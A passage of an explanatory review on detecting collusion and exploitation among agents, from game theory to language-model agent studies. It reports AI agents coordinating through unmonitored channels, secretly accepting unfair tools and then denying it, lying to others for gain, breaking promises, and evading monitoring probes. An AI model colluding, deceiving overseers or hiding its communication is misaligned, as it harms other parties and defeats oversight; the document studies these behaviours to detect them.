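# Detecting and countering collusive or exploitative agents in multi-agent systems

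## What counts as collusion and exploitation among agents

In a multi-agent system, several agents act in one environment, and what each gains depends partly on what the others do. The agents may be fixed programs that play a game, learning algorithms that set prices, or language-model agents, in which a large language model reads the rules, the history and any messages as text and chooses the next action. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent as working in a loop in which it plans, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again.

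Exploitation is when one agent profits by taking advantage of the others, and collusion is when several agents work together at the expense of the rest. Card rooms forbid collusion among people, and in financial markets it can be a crime. Collusion is hard to police, among both people and software agents, because each move in a collusive plan may be legal on its own. Researchers do not agree on what a detector of collusion among software agents should look for.

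### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

Much of the theory uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. In the version the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments in the 1980s, the payoffs are 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), yet two defectors get 1 each when they could have had 3. If the players take turns defecting over repeated rounds, each averages 2.5 points a round, which is still less than the 3 they would get by both cooperating.

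In the iterated version the same two players meet again and again. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, a player can then use its current move to reward or punish earlier ones. A strategy is a rule that picks the next move from the history so far. Two of the simplest ignore the history and always defect or always cooperate. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the opponent's previous move. Over 200 rounds, the strategy in each row earns these totals:

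| | Against always defect | Against always cooperate | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 200 | 1,000 | 204 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Tit-for-tat | 199 | 600 | 600 |

Always defect gets 5 points a round against an opponent that keeps cooperating no matter what. In a 200-round match against tit-for-tat, it gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 199. Tit-for-tat loses only that first round, and it gets 3 points a round with any opponent willing to cooperate. It never outscores its opponent in a match, but it does well overall because its good results against many opponents add up.

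The ranking therefore depends on who else is playing. If each of the three strategies plays the other two and a copy of itself, always defect scores highest, with 1,404 points, against 1,399 for tit-for-tat and 1,200 for always cooperate. With a second tit-for-tat player in the field, tit-for-tat leads with 1,999 and always defect falls to last with 1,608. Tit-for-tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments, the second against a field of 63 strategies. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) ran the surviving code 25,000 times and found that tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns and that the original field was especially favourable to it.

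A best response is the strategy that earns an agent the most, given what the others do. Against an opponent that always cooperates or always defects, the best response is to defect in every round. Against tit-for-tat, the best response is to cooperate, but a player who knows which round is last does better by defecting in it, scoring 602 points instead of 600. Axelrod's second tournament removed this advantage by not telling players how long the matches would last.

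Regret is the difference between what an agent earned and what the best alternative would have earned. The usual form, external regret, assumes the opponent's moves would have stayed the same, which is wrong when the opponent adapts to how others play. Suppose two tit-for-tat players cooperate through 200 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and earn 600 each. Defecting against those 200 cooperative moves would have earned 1,000, so each player's external regret is 400. But the opponent would have retaliated, and constant defection would have earned only 204. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that lets opponents react to the alternative strategy. Under that measure, each player's regret is only 2, the gain from defecting in the last round. The choice of measure affects learning as well as auditing, because,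 as Liu and colleagues note, two players who both minimise external regret in this game settle into mutual defection.

### Exploitation by one agent

An exploitative agent gains by making the agents it meets do worse than they would under fair play. Identifying one requires a baseline, meaning the behaviour or payoff an observer would expect without exploitation. If the baseline is mutual cooperation at 3 points a round for 200 rounds, always defect clearly exploits always cooperate: it earns 1,000 instead of 600, and its victim earns 0 instead of 600. Against tit-for-tat, always defect fails to exploit its opponent, finishing 5 points ahead but almost 400 below the baseline. Outscoring an opponent is therefore a poor test for exploitation. Some strategies are much better at exploiting others than constant defection is; an extortion strategy, for example, holds its surplus over the mutual-defection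 payoff at a fixed multiple of the opponent's.

An agent's moves can also be misleading. When always-defect plays tit-for-tat, both players defect in every round from the second onward, so an observer who arrived in round two could not tell the aggressor from the player defending itself.

### Three ways to define collusion

*Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) defines collusion as two or more parties deliberately cooperating to the detriment of the others. It separates collusion from cheating, which uses actions or information that the game does not allow. Two poker players who show each other their private cards are cheating. If one player raises whenever the other does, regardless of its cards, the pair is colluding, because the rules allow each raise but together the raises drive other players out of the hand.

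The word "deliberately" is hard to apply because a record of play does not show intent. Mazrooei and colleagues acknowledge this problem by including "accidental colluders" in their experiments, agents whose strategy happens to favour whoever sits on one side of them. Collusion is also hard to distinguish from cheating among language-model agents, because a private message between two of them may be either, depending on whether the designer thought of the channel as part of the game. Mazrooei and colleagues suspect that their method, which estimates each player's effect on every other player's winnings, would also detect cheating.

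In 2023 Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, took a different route and dropped intention and secrecy, on the ground that the harm is the same without them. Their definition compares two sets of strategies, a baseline π and an alternative π′. The alternative is weakly collusive if there are at least two colluders and at least one victim, no agent is both, and

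- every colluder expects a higher payoff under π′ than under π;
- every victim expects a lower one.

Strong collusion also requires both π and π′ to be Nash equilibria, in which each agent's strategy is a best response to the others'. Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma are shops that cooperate by fixing high prices. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises each shop's payoff from 1 to 3 and costs the customer money, so it is weakly collusive. If the shops play tit-for-tat in a game with no known end, it is also strongly collusive, because the retaliation that protects a player from exploitation also makes it unprofitable for either shop to cut its price.

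In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) object that the definition needs known payoffs, and that language models may not have coherent preferences that payoffs could be derived from. Their example is a recent incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated attacks on an outside company, Hugging Face, through unmonitored channels they had built. No agent was worse off, so a definition that requires a victim among the agents would not count this as collusion. Rose and colleagues instead require that the members of a group have communicated, which can include watching one another's past actions, and that all of them then take actions that an outside party, such as the operator, regards as harmful. They would have liked to require that the communication caused the harm, but testing that means rerunning events without the messages,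 which is not always possible.

The objection about preferences has less force where the environment keeps score. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) apply the weak definition to language models by using game points as payoffs. They don't apply the strong definition, because language models need not play equilibria and checking whether they do would take a separate analysis. A poker player who loses chips to a partner on purpose and later takes a share of the winnings seems a harder case for the weak definition. The definition requires every colluder to gain, so it misses this pair unless the payoffs include the later split.

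*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures collusion against the system's purpose rather than the agents' payoffs. It considers a team of language-model agents with a shared task and a score for how well the team does it. Holding the choices of agents outside the coalition at a baseline, it measures how far the coalition's choices lower the score from its normal level. If the drop is at least Δ, the coalition is "Δ-collusive". For example, if the normal score is 100 and the coalition's choices lower it to 88, the coalition is Δ-collusive for any Δ up to 12.

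An auditor can compute the drop in the objective without guessing at motives, but the drop alone does not show that anyone gained, since two incompetent agents can lower the score as much as two conspirators. A coalition that shifts reward from outsiders to itself and leaves the total unchanged causes no drop, unless the auditor uses another measure, as Nakamura and colleagues allow. The drop suits teams but not a market of rival sellers, who have no common score. The payoff comparison of Foxabbott and colleagues suits rivals with separate scores. A working definition has to cover both kinds of harm, so collusion here means two or more agents working together for their own benefit and to the detriment of others or of the system's stated goal. The agents that collude form a coalition, and all other agents in the environment are outsiders.

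### Tacit, agreed and legitimate coordination

Agents can work together without ever agreeing to. In tacit collusion each agent learns from the others' conduct that holding back pays. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) describes the pattern in pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error: they keep to a path that pays them more than competition would, at a third party's expense, and retaliate when one of them departs from it. Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, prove that sellers who minimise external regret can end up colluding, and that a broad class of other learners cannot in the same markets. (In the prisoner's dilemma low external regret leads to defection, but a pricing market leaves room for more outcomes.)

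Agreed collusion involves some exchange between the agents. Zeng and Rudzicz offered language-model agents a secret channel or hints, told them that the tool was unfair to the other players, and switched it on only if a chosen partner also consented. Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. An overseer may be able to read messages left by such an agreement, but has only the agents' conduct as evidence of tacit collusion.

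Much coordination is harmless, and it is often the reason for having several agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) treats collusion as one of three main ways multi-agent systems fail. A LessWrong post, *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, quotes the paper's definition of collusion as "undesirable cooperation". Secrecy seems a poor test of collusion, although one reader replied to the post that collusion is simply a secret agreement. Friends who plan a surprise party keep a secret without colluding, and many people called the OpenAI agents' conduct collusion even though the agents rarely seemed to be hiding from humans.

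Harm to someone else is not enough to make cooperation collusion either. A friend who improves a business plan hurts the firm's competitors, but nobody calls that collusion. In the post's sharper example, a monitoring model catches an agent trying to hack a data centre and reports it to human auditors, who shut the agent down. The monitor and the auditors have cooperated in a way that harms the agent. A norm about which harms are acceptable separates such cases from price-fixing. Payoffs do not contain that norm, so whoever runs a detector has to supply it, along with the baseline.

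### Who is watching, and what they can see

An observer that is also a player sees public moves, its own payoffs and the messages it receives, and it responds mainly through its own next move. An overseer of the whole system may see every agent's moves and payoffs, and the messages on all channels it knows about. If the overseer also runs the models, it can read their internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. It usually does this with an activation probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a property such as deception in those numbers.

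Ownership limits an overseer's view of the agents in a system. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared platforms where several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. An overseer can count on reaching every agent only in the first.

No single source of evidence is enough. Rose and colleagues found that agents in one environment stated their coordination in words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, and Nakamura and colleagues found that agents that planned in their messages to collude often did not do so. Asking the agents is also risky because their answers may be false. Zeng and Rudzicz had four newer models report whether they had accepted a secret tool when the system had already recorded that they had. The models denied it in 72 of 456 cases, almost always when the observer could see the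 public report but not the record.

### False alarms, recall and AUROC

A detector turns observations into a suspicion score or an alarm. Suppose one scores nine matches, four with collusion and five without:

| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Collusive matches | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Innocent matches | 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.55, the detector flags three of the four collusive matches and one of the five innocent ones. Its recall, the share of collusive matches it flags, is therefore 75%, and its false-alarm rate, the share of innocent matches it flags, is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but cuts recall to 50%.

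AUROC summarises the ranking without fixing a threshold, by giving the chance that a random guilty case scores above a random innocent one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the example, the collusive match scores higher in 16 of the 20 pairs of one collusive and one innocent match, so the AUROC is 0.8.

A detector with a good AUROC can still be useless as an alarm. If every score in the example fell by 0.3, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but the threshold of 0.55 would catch only one collusive match in four. Rose and colleagues cite a follow-up study of their own probes, which found that when colluding agents knew about the monitoring, the probes largely kept their ranking, but recall at a fixed threshold could fall sharply.

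When collusion is rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. Among 10,000 matches of which 100 are collusive, a detector with 75% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate raises 75 correct alarms and 1,980 false ones, so about one alarm in 27 is right. That may be accurate enough for deciding where to look, but it is far too inaccurate for punishing anyone. Mazrooei and colleagues accordingly offer their scores as a screening tool to help human investigators choose whom to examine first, not as statistical proof that two players colluded.

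## How one exploitative agent changes what others earn and do

An extortion strategy, unlike one that always defects, can exploit an opponent that tries to maximise its own score, because it cooperates just often enough to make full cooperation the opponent's best response. Press and Dyson (2012) introduced these strategies in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. Until then, researchers had generally assumed that no simple strategy could force an unfair split in this game.

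### Forcing a two-to-one split

An extortion strategy needs only the outcome of the previous round. It consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome. The example here is Extort-2, which the Axelrod library's *Overview of past Tournaments* lists as an entry in Stewart and Plotkin's tournament.

Write x for the extortioner's average points per round and y for the opponent's. Mutual defection pays 1, so the two surpluses are x − 1 and y − 1. In a long match, Extort-2 guarantees that

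x − 1 = 2(y − 1)

whatever the opponent does. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma games*, give a short proof. Count a round as 1 if the extortioner cooperated and 0 if it defected. After mutual cooperation the count was 1, and the expected count for the next round is 8/9, a change of −1/9. The other outcomes work the same way:

| Previous round | Points (extortioner, opponent) | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Expected change in the count | Extortioner's surplus minus twice the opponent's |
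|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 8/9 | −1/9 | −2 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0, 5 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −9 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 5, 0 | 1/3 | +1/3 | +6 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the expected change is one eighteenth of the last column. Over a long match, the changes must average out to zero because the count stays between 0 and 1. The last column must therefore average zero too, which means that the extortioner's average surplus is twice the opponent's. The opponent's choices affect how often each row occurs, but the changes still average out to zero.

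Press and Dyson construct such strategies by working backwards. They pick a ratio χ and a scale φ, and set the change after each outcome to φ times the extortioner's surplus minus χ times the opponent's. With Axelrod's payoffs, the four probabilities are

1 − 2φ(χ − 1), 1 − φ(4χ + 1), φ(χ + 4) and 0.

Setting χ = 2 and φ = 1/18 gives cooperation probabilities of 8/9, 1/2, 1/3 and 0. The scale φ can be any positive value up to 1/(4χ + 1), here 1/9, and doesn't affect the long-run scores. Setting χ = 1 and φ = 1/5 gives tit-for-tat, which is therefore the fair member of the same family.

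Against an opponent that always cooperates, only the first and third rows occur. Extort-2 leaves mutual cooperation with probability 1/9 and returns to it with probability 1/3, so both players cooperate in three quarters of rounds. The extortioner averages 3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 5 = 3.5 points a round, and the victim averages 3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 0 = 2.25. Their surpluses are 2.5 and 1.25, a ratio of two to one. Compared with mutual cooperation, which earns each player 3 points a round, the extortioner gains 0.5 and the victim loses 0.75. The pair's total falls only from 6 to 5.75.

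### Why the victim gives in

The victim can refuse to cooperate, but refusing costs it points. If it cooperates at random in a fixed share of rounds, the average scores are:

| Share of rounds in which the victim cooperates | Victim | Extort-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.39 | 1.79 |
| 50% | 1.74 | 2.47 |
| 75% | 2.02 | 3.05 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 3.50 |

The victim's score rises all the way to full cooperation, and Press and Dyson report that no other strategy earns it more.

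The incentive exists even when both players have settled into defecting. Suppose the victim then cooperates once and goes back to defecting. It loses 1 point in that round. Extort-2 cooperates in the next round with probability 1/3, and after each round in which it cooperates alone, it does so again with probability 1/2, for an average of 2/3 of a round in total. The victim earns 5 points instead of 1 in each of those rounds, which adds 8/3 points on average. After subtracting the point it lost, the victim gains 5/3 on average, and the extortioner gains 10/3.

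A learner that follows only its own payoff should therefore drift towards full cooperation. Press and Dyson simulated an extortioner with a ratio of 5 against opponents that changed their strategy in small steps, each raising their own score. In every run the extortioner reached its maximum of 3.94 points a round and the opponent got 1.59, but Press and Dyson have no proof that this always happens.

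An extortioner that sets a higher ratio takes more from the victim but gives it less reason to cooperate. At a ratio of 3, the extortioner's best score is 3.73 and the victim's is 1.91. As the ratio grows without limit, the extortioner's best score approaches 4.33 and the victim's falls toward 1, which the victim could also get by always defecting.

Holding out makes sense only if it might change the extortioner's strategy. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A victim that thinks its opponent can adjust may refuse in the hope of a better offer. Against a fixed program, refusing lowers both players' payoffs, and a longer memory does not help the victim.

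Ichinose and Masuda (2018) show in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* that extortion strategies exist only if the chance of another round is high enough. With Axelrod's payoffs, an exact two-to-one split requires that chance to be at least 7/9.

### Extortioners in evolving populations

Extortioners do badly against each other. When two Extort-2 players meet, each one's surplus must be twice the other's, which is possible only if both are zero, so each earns 1 point a round. In a population of Extort-2 players, a newcomer that always cooperates earns 2.25 while the others earn 1 from one another. The advantage reverses among unconditional cooperators, where a lone extortioner earns 3.5 while the cooperators earn 3 from one another. With only these two types, the population balances at two extortioners for every five cooperators.

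That balance is fragile. Hilbe and colleagues found that always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift can each invade such a mixture. (Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one.) They also simulated populations in which players copy more successful ones and occasionally try something new. When the only choices were always defect and win-stay lose-shift, defection dominated. Adding extortioners helped cooperation get started, although extortion was never the most common strategy. An extortioner does no worse than a defector among defectors, so extortion can spread by chance, and once defectors are rare, win-stay lose-shift takes over if the population is large enough.

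Hilbe and colleagues then allowed any strategy that depends only on the previous round. Selection favoured extortion only in very small populations, where an extortioner has fewer other extortioners to meet. In the preprint, *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012), the limit was about ten players.

Extortion can last in a large population if the extortioners target a different population, because they then never play each other. The preprint models this case with a host species and the microbes living inside it. Neither could extort the other when both adapted at the same speed, but hosts that adapted much more slowly came to extort the microbes and, in the preprint's example, took more than 90% of the surplus on average. A fixed program that plays against learning agents is an extreme case of slow adaptation, because it doesn't adapt at all.

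### Extortion against human players

People don't always maximise their own payoff when another player exploits them. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students in Germany each played 60 rounds against a computer program. The students didn't know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program. Mutual cooperation paid each player €0.30 a round and mutual defection paid each €0.10. If only one player defected, the defector got €0.50 and the cooperator got nothing.

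Two of the four programs were extortionate, with ratios of 3 and 1.5. The other two were generous: they also tied the two scores together, but they took the larger share of any shortfall from mutual cooperation. Under all four, a student would earn the most by cooperating in every round. The average payoffs per round were:

| Program | Program earned | Student earned |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | €0.192 | €0.128 |
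| Mild extortion | €0.208 | €0.165 |
| Mild generosity | €0.235 | €0.260 |
| Strong generosity | €0.237 | €0.280 |

The extortionate programs outscored the students but earned less than the generous programs did. If the students had cooperated fully, the strong extortioner would have averaged about €0.37, nearly twice what it got. Instead, students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortionate programs and 67.7% against generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one in 30 facing a generous program.

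Students also lost money by refusing to cooperate. Cutting cooperation by 10% against the strong extortioner cost a student €0.011 a round and the program €0.029. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the refusals as punishment, and more than half of the students said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions. The students may also have needed more time to learn what paid best, although they learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complex and offered similar incentives.

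A later experiment seems to weaken the case against extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* varied match length and whether participants knew they were playing a computer. In long matches where participants knew this, the extortionate program earned more than the generous one, and more than half of the extortioners finished above the mutual-cooperation payoff. This fits Press and Dyson's argument, since there is little point in punishing a program that will not change.

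People can also extort one another if they have some additional power. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some participants could replace a partner. The 13 who used this power to extort earned 27.1 cents on average, compared with 22.1 for the 16 who did not. The extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that extortion succeeded only in games where it could be part of a Nash equilibrium, and that cooperation broke down in the other games.

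### One free rider in a group

In a pair, the victim can withhold cooperation from the agent exploiting it, but in a group this is harder because withholding also hurts the innocent members. *Corrupted by Reasoning (2025)*, a study of free-riding by reasoning models, describes the standard example, the public-goods game, in which each player decides how much of an endowment to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by a factor greater than 1 but smaller than the number of players, then divides the result equally among everyone.

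Suppose four players have 10 points each, and whatever they contribute to a shared pot is doubled and split equally among them. If all contribute everything, each ends with 20. If one keeps its 10 points, each player receives 15 from the pot, so the free rider ends with 25 and the others with 15. Compared with full contribution, the free rider gains 5 points and the other three together lose 15, before anyone reacts.

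Among people, the way others react to an exploitative group member usually makes the loss larger. In *One bad apple*, de Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2014) measured participants' social preferences and then assembled groups with different mixtures of types. Selfish members contributed less and also lowered the contributions of conditional cooperators, people who give if others do. Conditional cooperators' contributions fell further when a group had more selfish members, and telling participants about the mixture of types did not change these results.

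Extortion in the strict sense is also possible in groups, but *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* shows that it becomes harder to enforce as the group grows. An ordinary free rider can exploit the group without controlling the others' scores.

Language-model groups often react differently from human ones. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions (2026)* found that first-round contributions were close to human levels in eight of eleven models, but contributions did not then decline as they do among people. Falling contributions are therefore an unreliable sign that a group of language-model agents includes a free rider.

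The victims may even contribute more. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, placed four copies of the model Gemma-3-12B in a game about a shared apple crop. In each of 30 rounds an agent either harvested a share of the apples or earned nothing and cleaned up waste, which reduces the crop if it builds up. One agent had instructions to deceive the others for its own benefit. The other three were either benevolent or neutral, where a neutral agent simply tries to maximise its own payoff. Average payoffs per round were:

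| The three hosts | Messages allowed | Deceptive agent | Each host | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | No | 3.76 | 2.14 | 10.18 |
| Benevolent | Yes | 7.13 | 1.38 | 11.27 |
| Neutral | No | 3.92 | 2.03 | 10.01 |
| Neutral | Yes | 7.87 | 1.21 | 11.50 |

When agents could send messages, the deceptive agent claimed to be cleaning in 43.1% of the rounds in which it harvested. The hosts cleaned in 71–78% of rounds instead of 62–63%, and the deceptive agent took most of the extra apples. The group's total score rose even though three of its four members earned less, so checking only for a drop in that score would have missed the exploitation.

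Without messages, an instruction to deceive made little difference. A neutral agent among three benevolent hosts earned 4.03 and left them 1.72 each, slightly less than the deceptive agent left them. Deception also failed in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, where a partner can retaliate directly. A deceptive agent averaged 1.69 points a round against a neutral one, while two neutral agents averaged 2.33 against each other.

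One exploiter can also destroy the resource. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) simulated five language-model agents fishing a lake that held 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, so the agents can take 10 tons each indefinitely. Five copies of the reference model, Qwen3-32B, kept the lake going for the full 12 months in all five runs. Kumar and colleagues then replaced one of the five agents with a copy trained on documents that described the users of AI assistants as exploitative. None of the 15 groups with this "antisocial" agent lasted 12 months, and they lasted 3.7 months on average.

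Much of the damage happened in the first month. The antisocial agent caught 23.3 tons on average and the others 10 each, which left about 37 tons to grow back to 73. Even if the antisocial agent had then stopped fishing, the other four would have emptied the lake within a few months by continuing to take 10 tons each. They could save it only by accepting less than their fair share. The antisocial agent kept catching more than the others in later months, and in 82% of the months that followed a promise, it caught more than it had promised. In one run it planned to catch 12 tons despite an agreed limit of 10, because it could pass off the difference as a mistake.

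A group can collapse without an exploiter. *Draining the Energy Commons (2026)* notes that most language-model groups in GovSim, the 2024 benchmark that the lake comes from, failed to preserve their resource even though no exploiter had been planted. Kumar and colleagues' result is stronger because they started from groups that could sustain the lake and ran a control for the extra training. In that control, the replacement agent learned from documents about helpful users, and 14 of 15 groups lasted the full year.

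## How a colluding group changes what outsiders earn and do

Some members of a colluding group can give up their own scores to help another member win, which a lone exploiter cannot do. This happened in 2004, when researchers reran Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournament for its twentieth anniversary and let entrants submit more than one program. A team from the University of Southampton took the top three places in a field of 223. The university's announcement (2004) credited a method that let agents "recognise and collude with one another".

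### How the Southampton team won

The programs could communicate only through their moves. Each one opened every match with a fixed sequence of cooperations and defections, and checked whether its opponent had played one of the team's sequences. In their own account of the method, Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, describe a team with one leader and several ordinary members:

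- When a member meets the leader, the member always cooperates and the leader always defects, so the leader gets 5 points a round and the member gets 0.
- When two members meet, they always cooperate and get 3 points each.
- When a member meets an outsider, it always defects, which holds most outsiders to about 1 point a round.

Against outsiders, the leader plays an ordinary strategy such as tit-for-tat.

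Slany and Kienreich, who entered a rival team, list the top scores in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. The winning Southampton program scored 117,057 points, 16% more than the best outsider, grim trigger, which scored 100,611. Grim trigger cooperates until its opponent first defects, then defects for the rest of the match. *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that the Southampton team had 60 programs, while Slany and Kienreich counted 112 but were not sure that all of them worked together.

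The Southampton team probably also changed the order among the outsiders. Grim trigger finished just ahead of Slany and Kienreich's solo entry, a forgiving version of tit-for-tat that occasionally offers to cooperate again after repeated defections. Such offers are useful against an opponent that might accept them, but the Southampton members never accepted. Slany and Kienreich think this is why grim trigger, an unforgiving strategy, did so well.

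Recognition is harder when moves can go wrong, as they did in one league of the tournament. A longer opening sequence is less likely to match an outsider's moves by accident, but it uses up rounds. In experiments by Rogers and colleagues, about seven moves worked best when there were no errors. If one move in ten goes wrong, two programs with seven-move sequences recognise each other only if all 14 moves come out right, a probability of 0.9¹⁴, or 23%. The team therefore used an error-correcting code, which spreads a short password over 15 moves so that the other program can still read it if up to three are wrong. This raised the chance of recognition to 89%.

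To measure the effect on outsiders, Rogers and colleagues added teams of different sizes to a field of 18 standard strategies, with one move in ten going wrong. The average points per round were:

| | Team of two | Team of five |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 2.344 | 2.568 |
| Ordinary members | 2.219 | 2.294 |
| Best outsider | 2.347 | 2.218 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.207 | 2.103 |
| Always cooperate | 1.996 | 1.820 |

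Every outsider earned less when the team was larger. The always-cooperate strategy lost the most because it keeps cooperating with team members that defect against it. A team of two produced the winner in 48% of tournaments and a team of five in 96%, although the leader's strategy was only tit-for-tat.

The ordinary members of the larger team also did better than every outsider. Outsiders retaliated against each other's accidental defections, which kept disrupting their cooperation, while team members that had recognised each other ignored such errors. These members gained more from one another than they gave the leader.

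The helpers did much worse in the real competition of 2005 than in the simulations. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) analyses the competition's noisy league, where three entrants each appear to have submitted a leader with 19 helpers. The two best leaders took first and second place, averaging 433.8 and 414.1 points a match. Au and Nau's own program, which worked alone, came third with 408.0. But the two teams' averages, including helpers, were only 379.9 and 351.7, below the 388.2 of plain tit-for-tat. The stronger field may explain the difference from the simulations, since many of the 2005 programs could keep cooperating despite errors.

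The teams also changed how outsiders behaved. When tit-for-tat played programs outside the three teams, both sides cooperated in 33% of rounds and both defected in 27%. Over all its matches, including those against team programs, mutual cooperation fell to 23% and mutual defection rose to 42%, because tit-for-tat copied the helpers' defections. Au and Nau calculate that their program would have won if each team had been limited to ten programs.

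### Godfathers and hitmen

Slany and Kienreich built a similar group, with a "Godfather" that exploits obedient "Hitmen". Its programs identify each other repeatedly during a match, because an outsider that happened to play the right opening could otherwise exploit a Hitman until the end. At each check, the Godfather cooperates once and the Hitman defects once. The Godfather's next two moves encode whether to wait 8, 15, 19 or 26 rounds before the next check. If either program departs from the pattern, the other stops treating it as an ally.

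In 2004 the Godfather finished sixth with 96,291 points. Slany and Kienreich had also submitted a group with more than 10,000 helpers, but the organisers admitted only one of the helpers. Each additional helper would have given its leader 1,000 points over 200 rounds and every other player only 200. Slany and Kienreich calculate that with 100 more helpers, the Godfather would have scored 196,291 and the Southampton winner 137,057. In the main league of 2005, the organisers accepted 20 helpers, called Hitmen, in a field of 192, and the Godfather won.

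Slany and Kienreich also entered a secret ally in 2004 under the name of an invented student. A program from the same secret group finished fifth in 2005, and the organisers apparently didn't notice.

### A small tournament

Suppose six players each play the other five for 200 rounds. If all six play tit-for-tat, each scores 3,000. Now let three of them form a group, and assume that its members know one another and need no opening code. The scores depend on how the group behaves:

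| The group of three | Leader | Each other member | Each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two helpers let the leader exploit them and play tit-for-tat against outsiders | 3,800 | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| Two helpers let the leader exploit them and always defect against outsiders | 3,800 | 1,212 | 2,198 |
| Three equal members cooperate with one another and always defect against outsiders | – | 1,812 | 1,797 |

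In the second row, the leader gets 600 points from each of the three outsiders and 1,000 from each helper. A helper gets 204 from each outsider, 600 from the other helper and nothing from the leader. An outsider gets 600 each from the leader and the other two outsiders, and 199 from each helper.

The leader scores the same whether or not the helpers attack the outsiders. With peaceful helpers, the outsiders lose first place but no points. When the helpers are hostile, each outsider loses 802 points, which widens the leader's margin from 800 points to 1,602. The group's three members then score 6,224 points in total, instead of the 9,000 they would have had by playing tit-for-tat, so the strategy makes sense only if winning matters more than points.

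The helpers in the first two rows lose points, like the poker player who deliberately loses chips to a partner. The weak definition of collusion therefore covers neither group unless the payoffs include the team's place in the ranking.

### Which groups survive in an evolving population

In an evolving population, strategies with higher scores leave more copies, but a helper's score does not rise when its leader wins. In the example, hostile helpers score 1,212 while the outsiders score 2,198, so the helpers decline. Without them, the leader is an ordinary tit-for-tat player. Li, Li and colleagues (2018) make the same criticism of the Southampton design in *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

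A group of equals can persist because no member has to sacrifice itself, but in a population of tit-for-tat players, members who defect against all outsiders come out ahead only if they make up about half the population or more. In a six-player example, two members score 1,416 each while the four outsiders score 2,198 each. With five members, each member scores 2,604 and the one outsider scores 995. A group in the majority is therefore very hard to displace. A group can start much more easily among players that always defect, because a member earns 3 points a round from a fellow member, while defectors earn 1 from one another.

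Self-sacrifice can also survive if the population keeps producing new helpers. Li and colleagues simulated this on a 200-by-200 grid in which each player meets only its eight neighbours. After every generation, the highest scorer in a neighbourhood takes over the site at its centre. All members of the colluding group start as leaders, and in each generation a leader has a 70% chance of becoming a helper. The helpers keep dying out, but the leaders whose scores they raised take over new sites, and most of these leaders then become helpers. Starting from 20% of the sites, the group beat each of six opposing strategies, including tit-for-tat and always defect, within 200 generations.

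This depends on the rule that the best scorer takes the whole site, which makes one very high score worth more than several moderate ones.

### Pricing algorithms

When sellers in a market collude, their customers pay higher prices. A seller outside the coalition may benefit, because it can charge slightly less than the colluders and take some of their sales.

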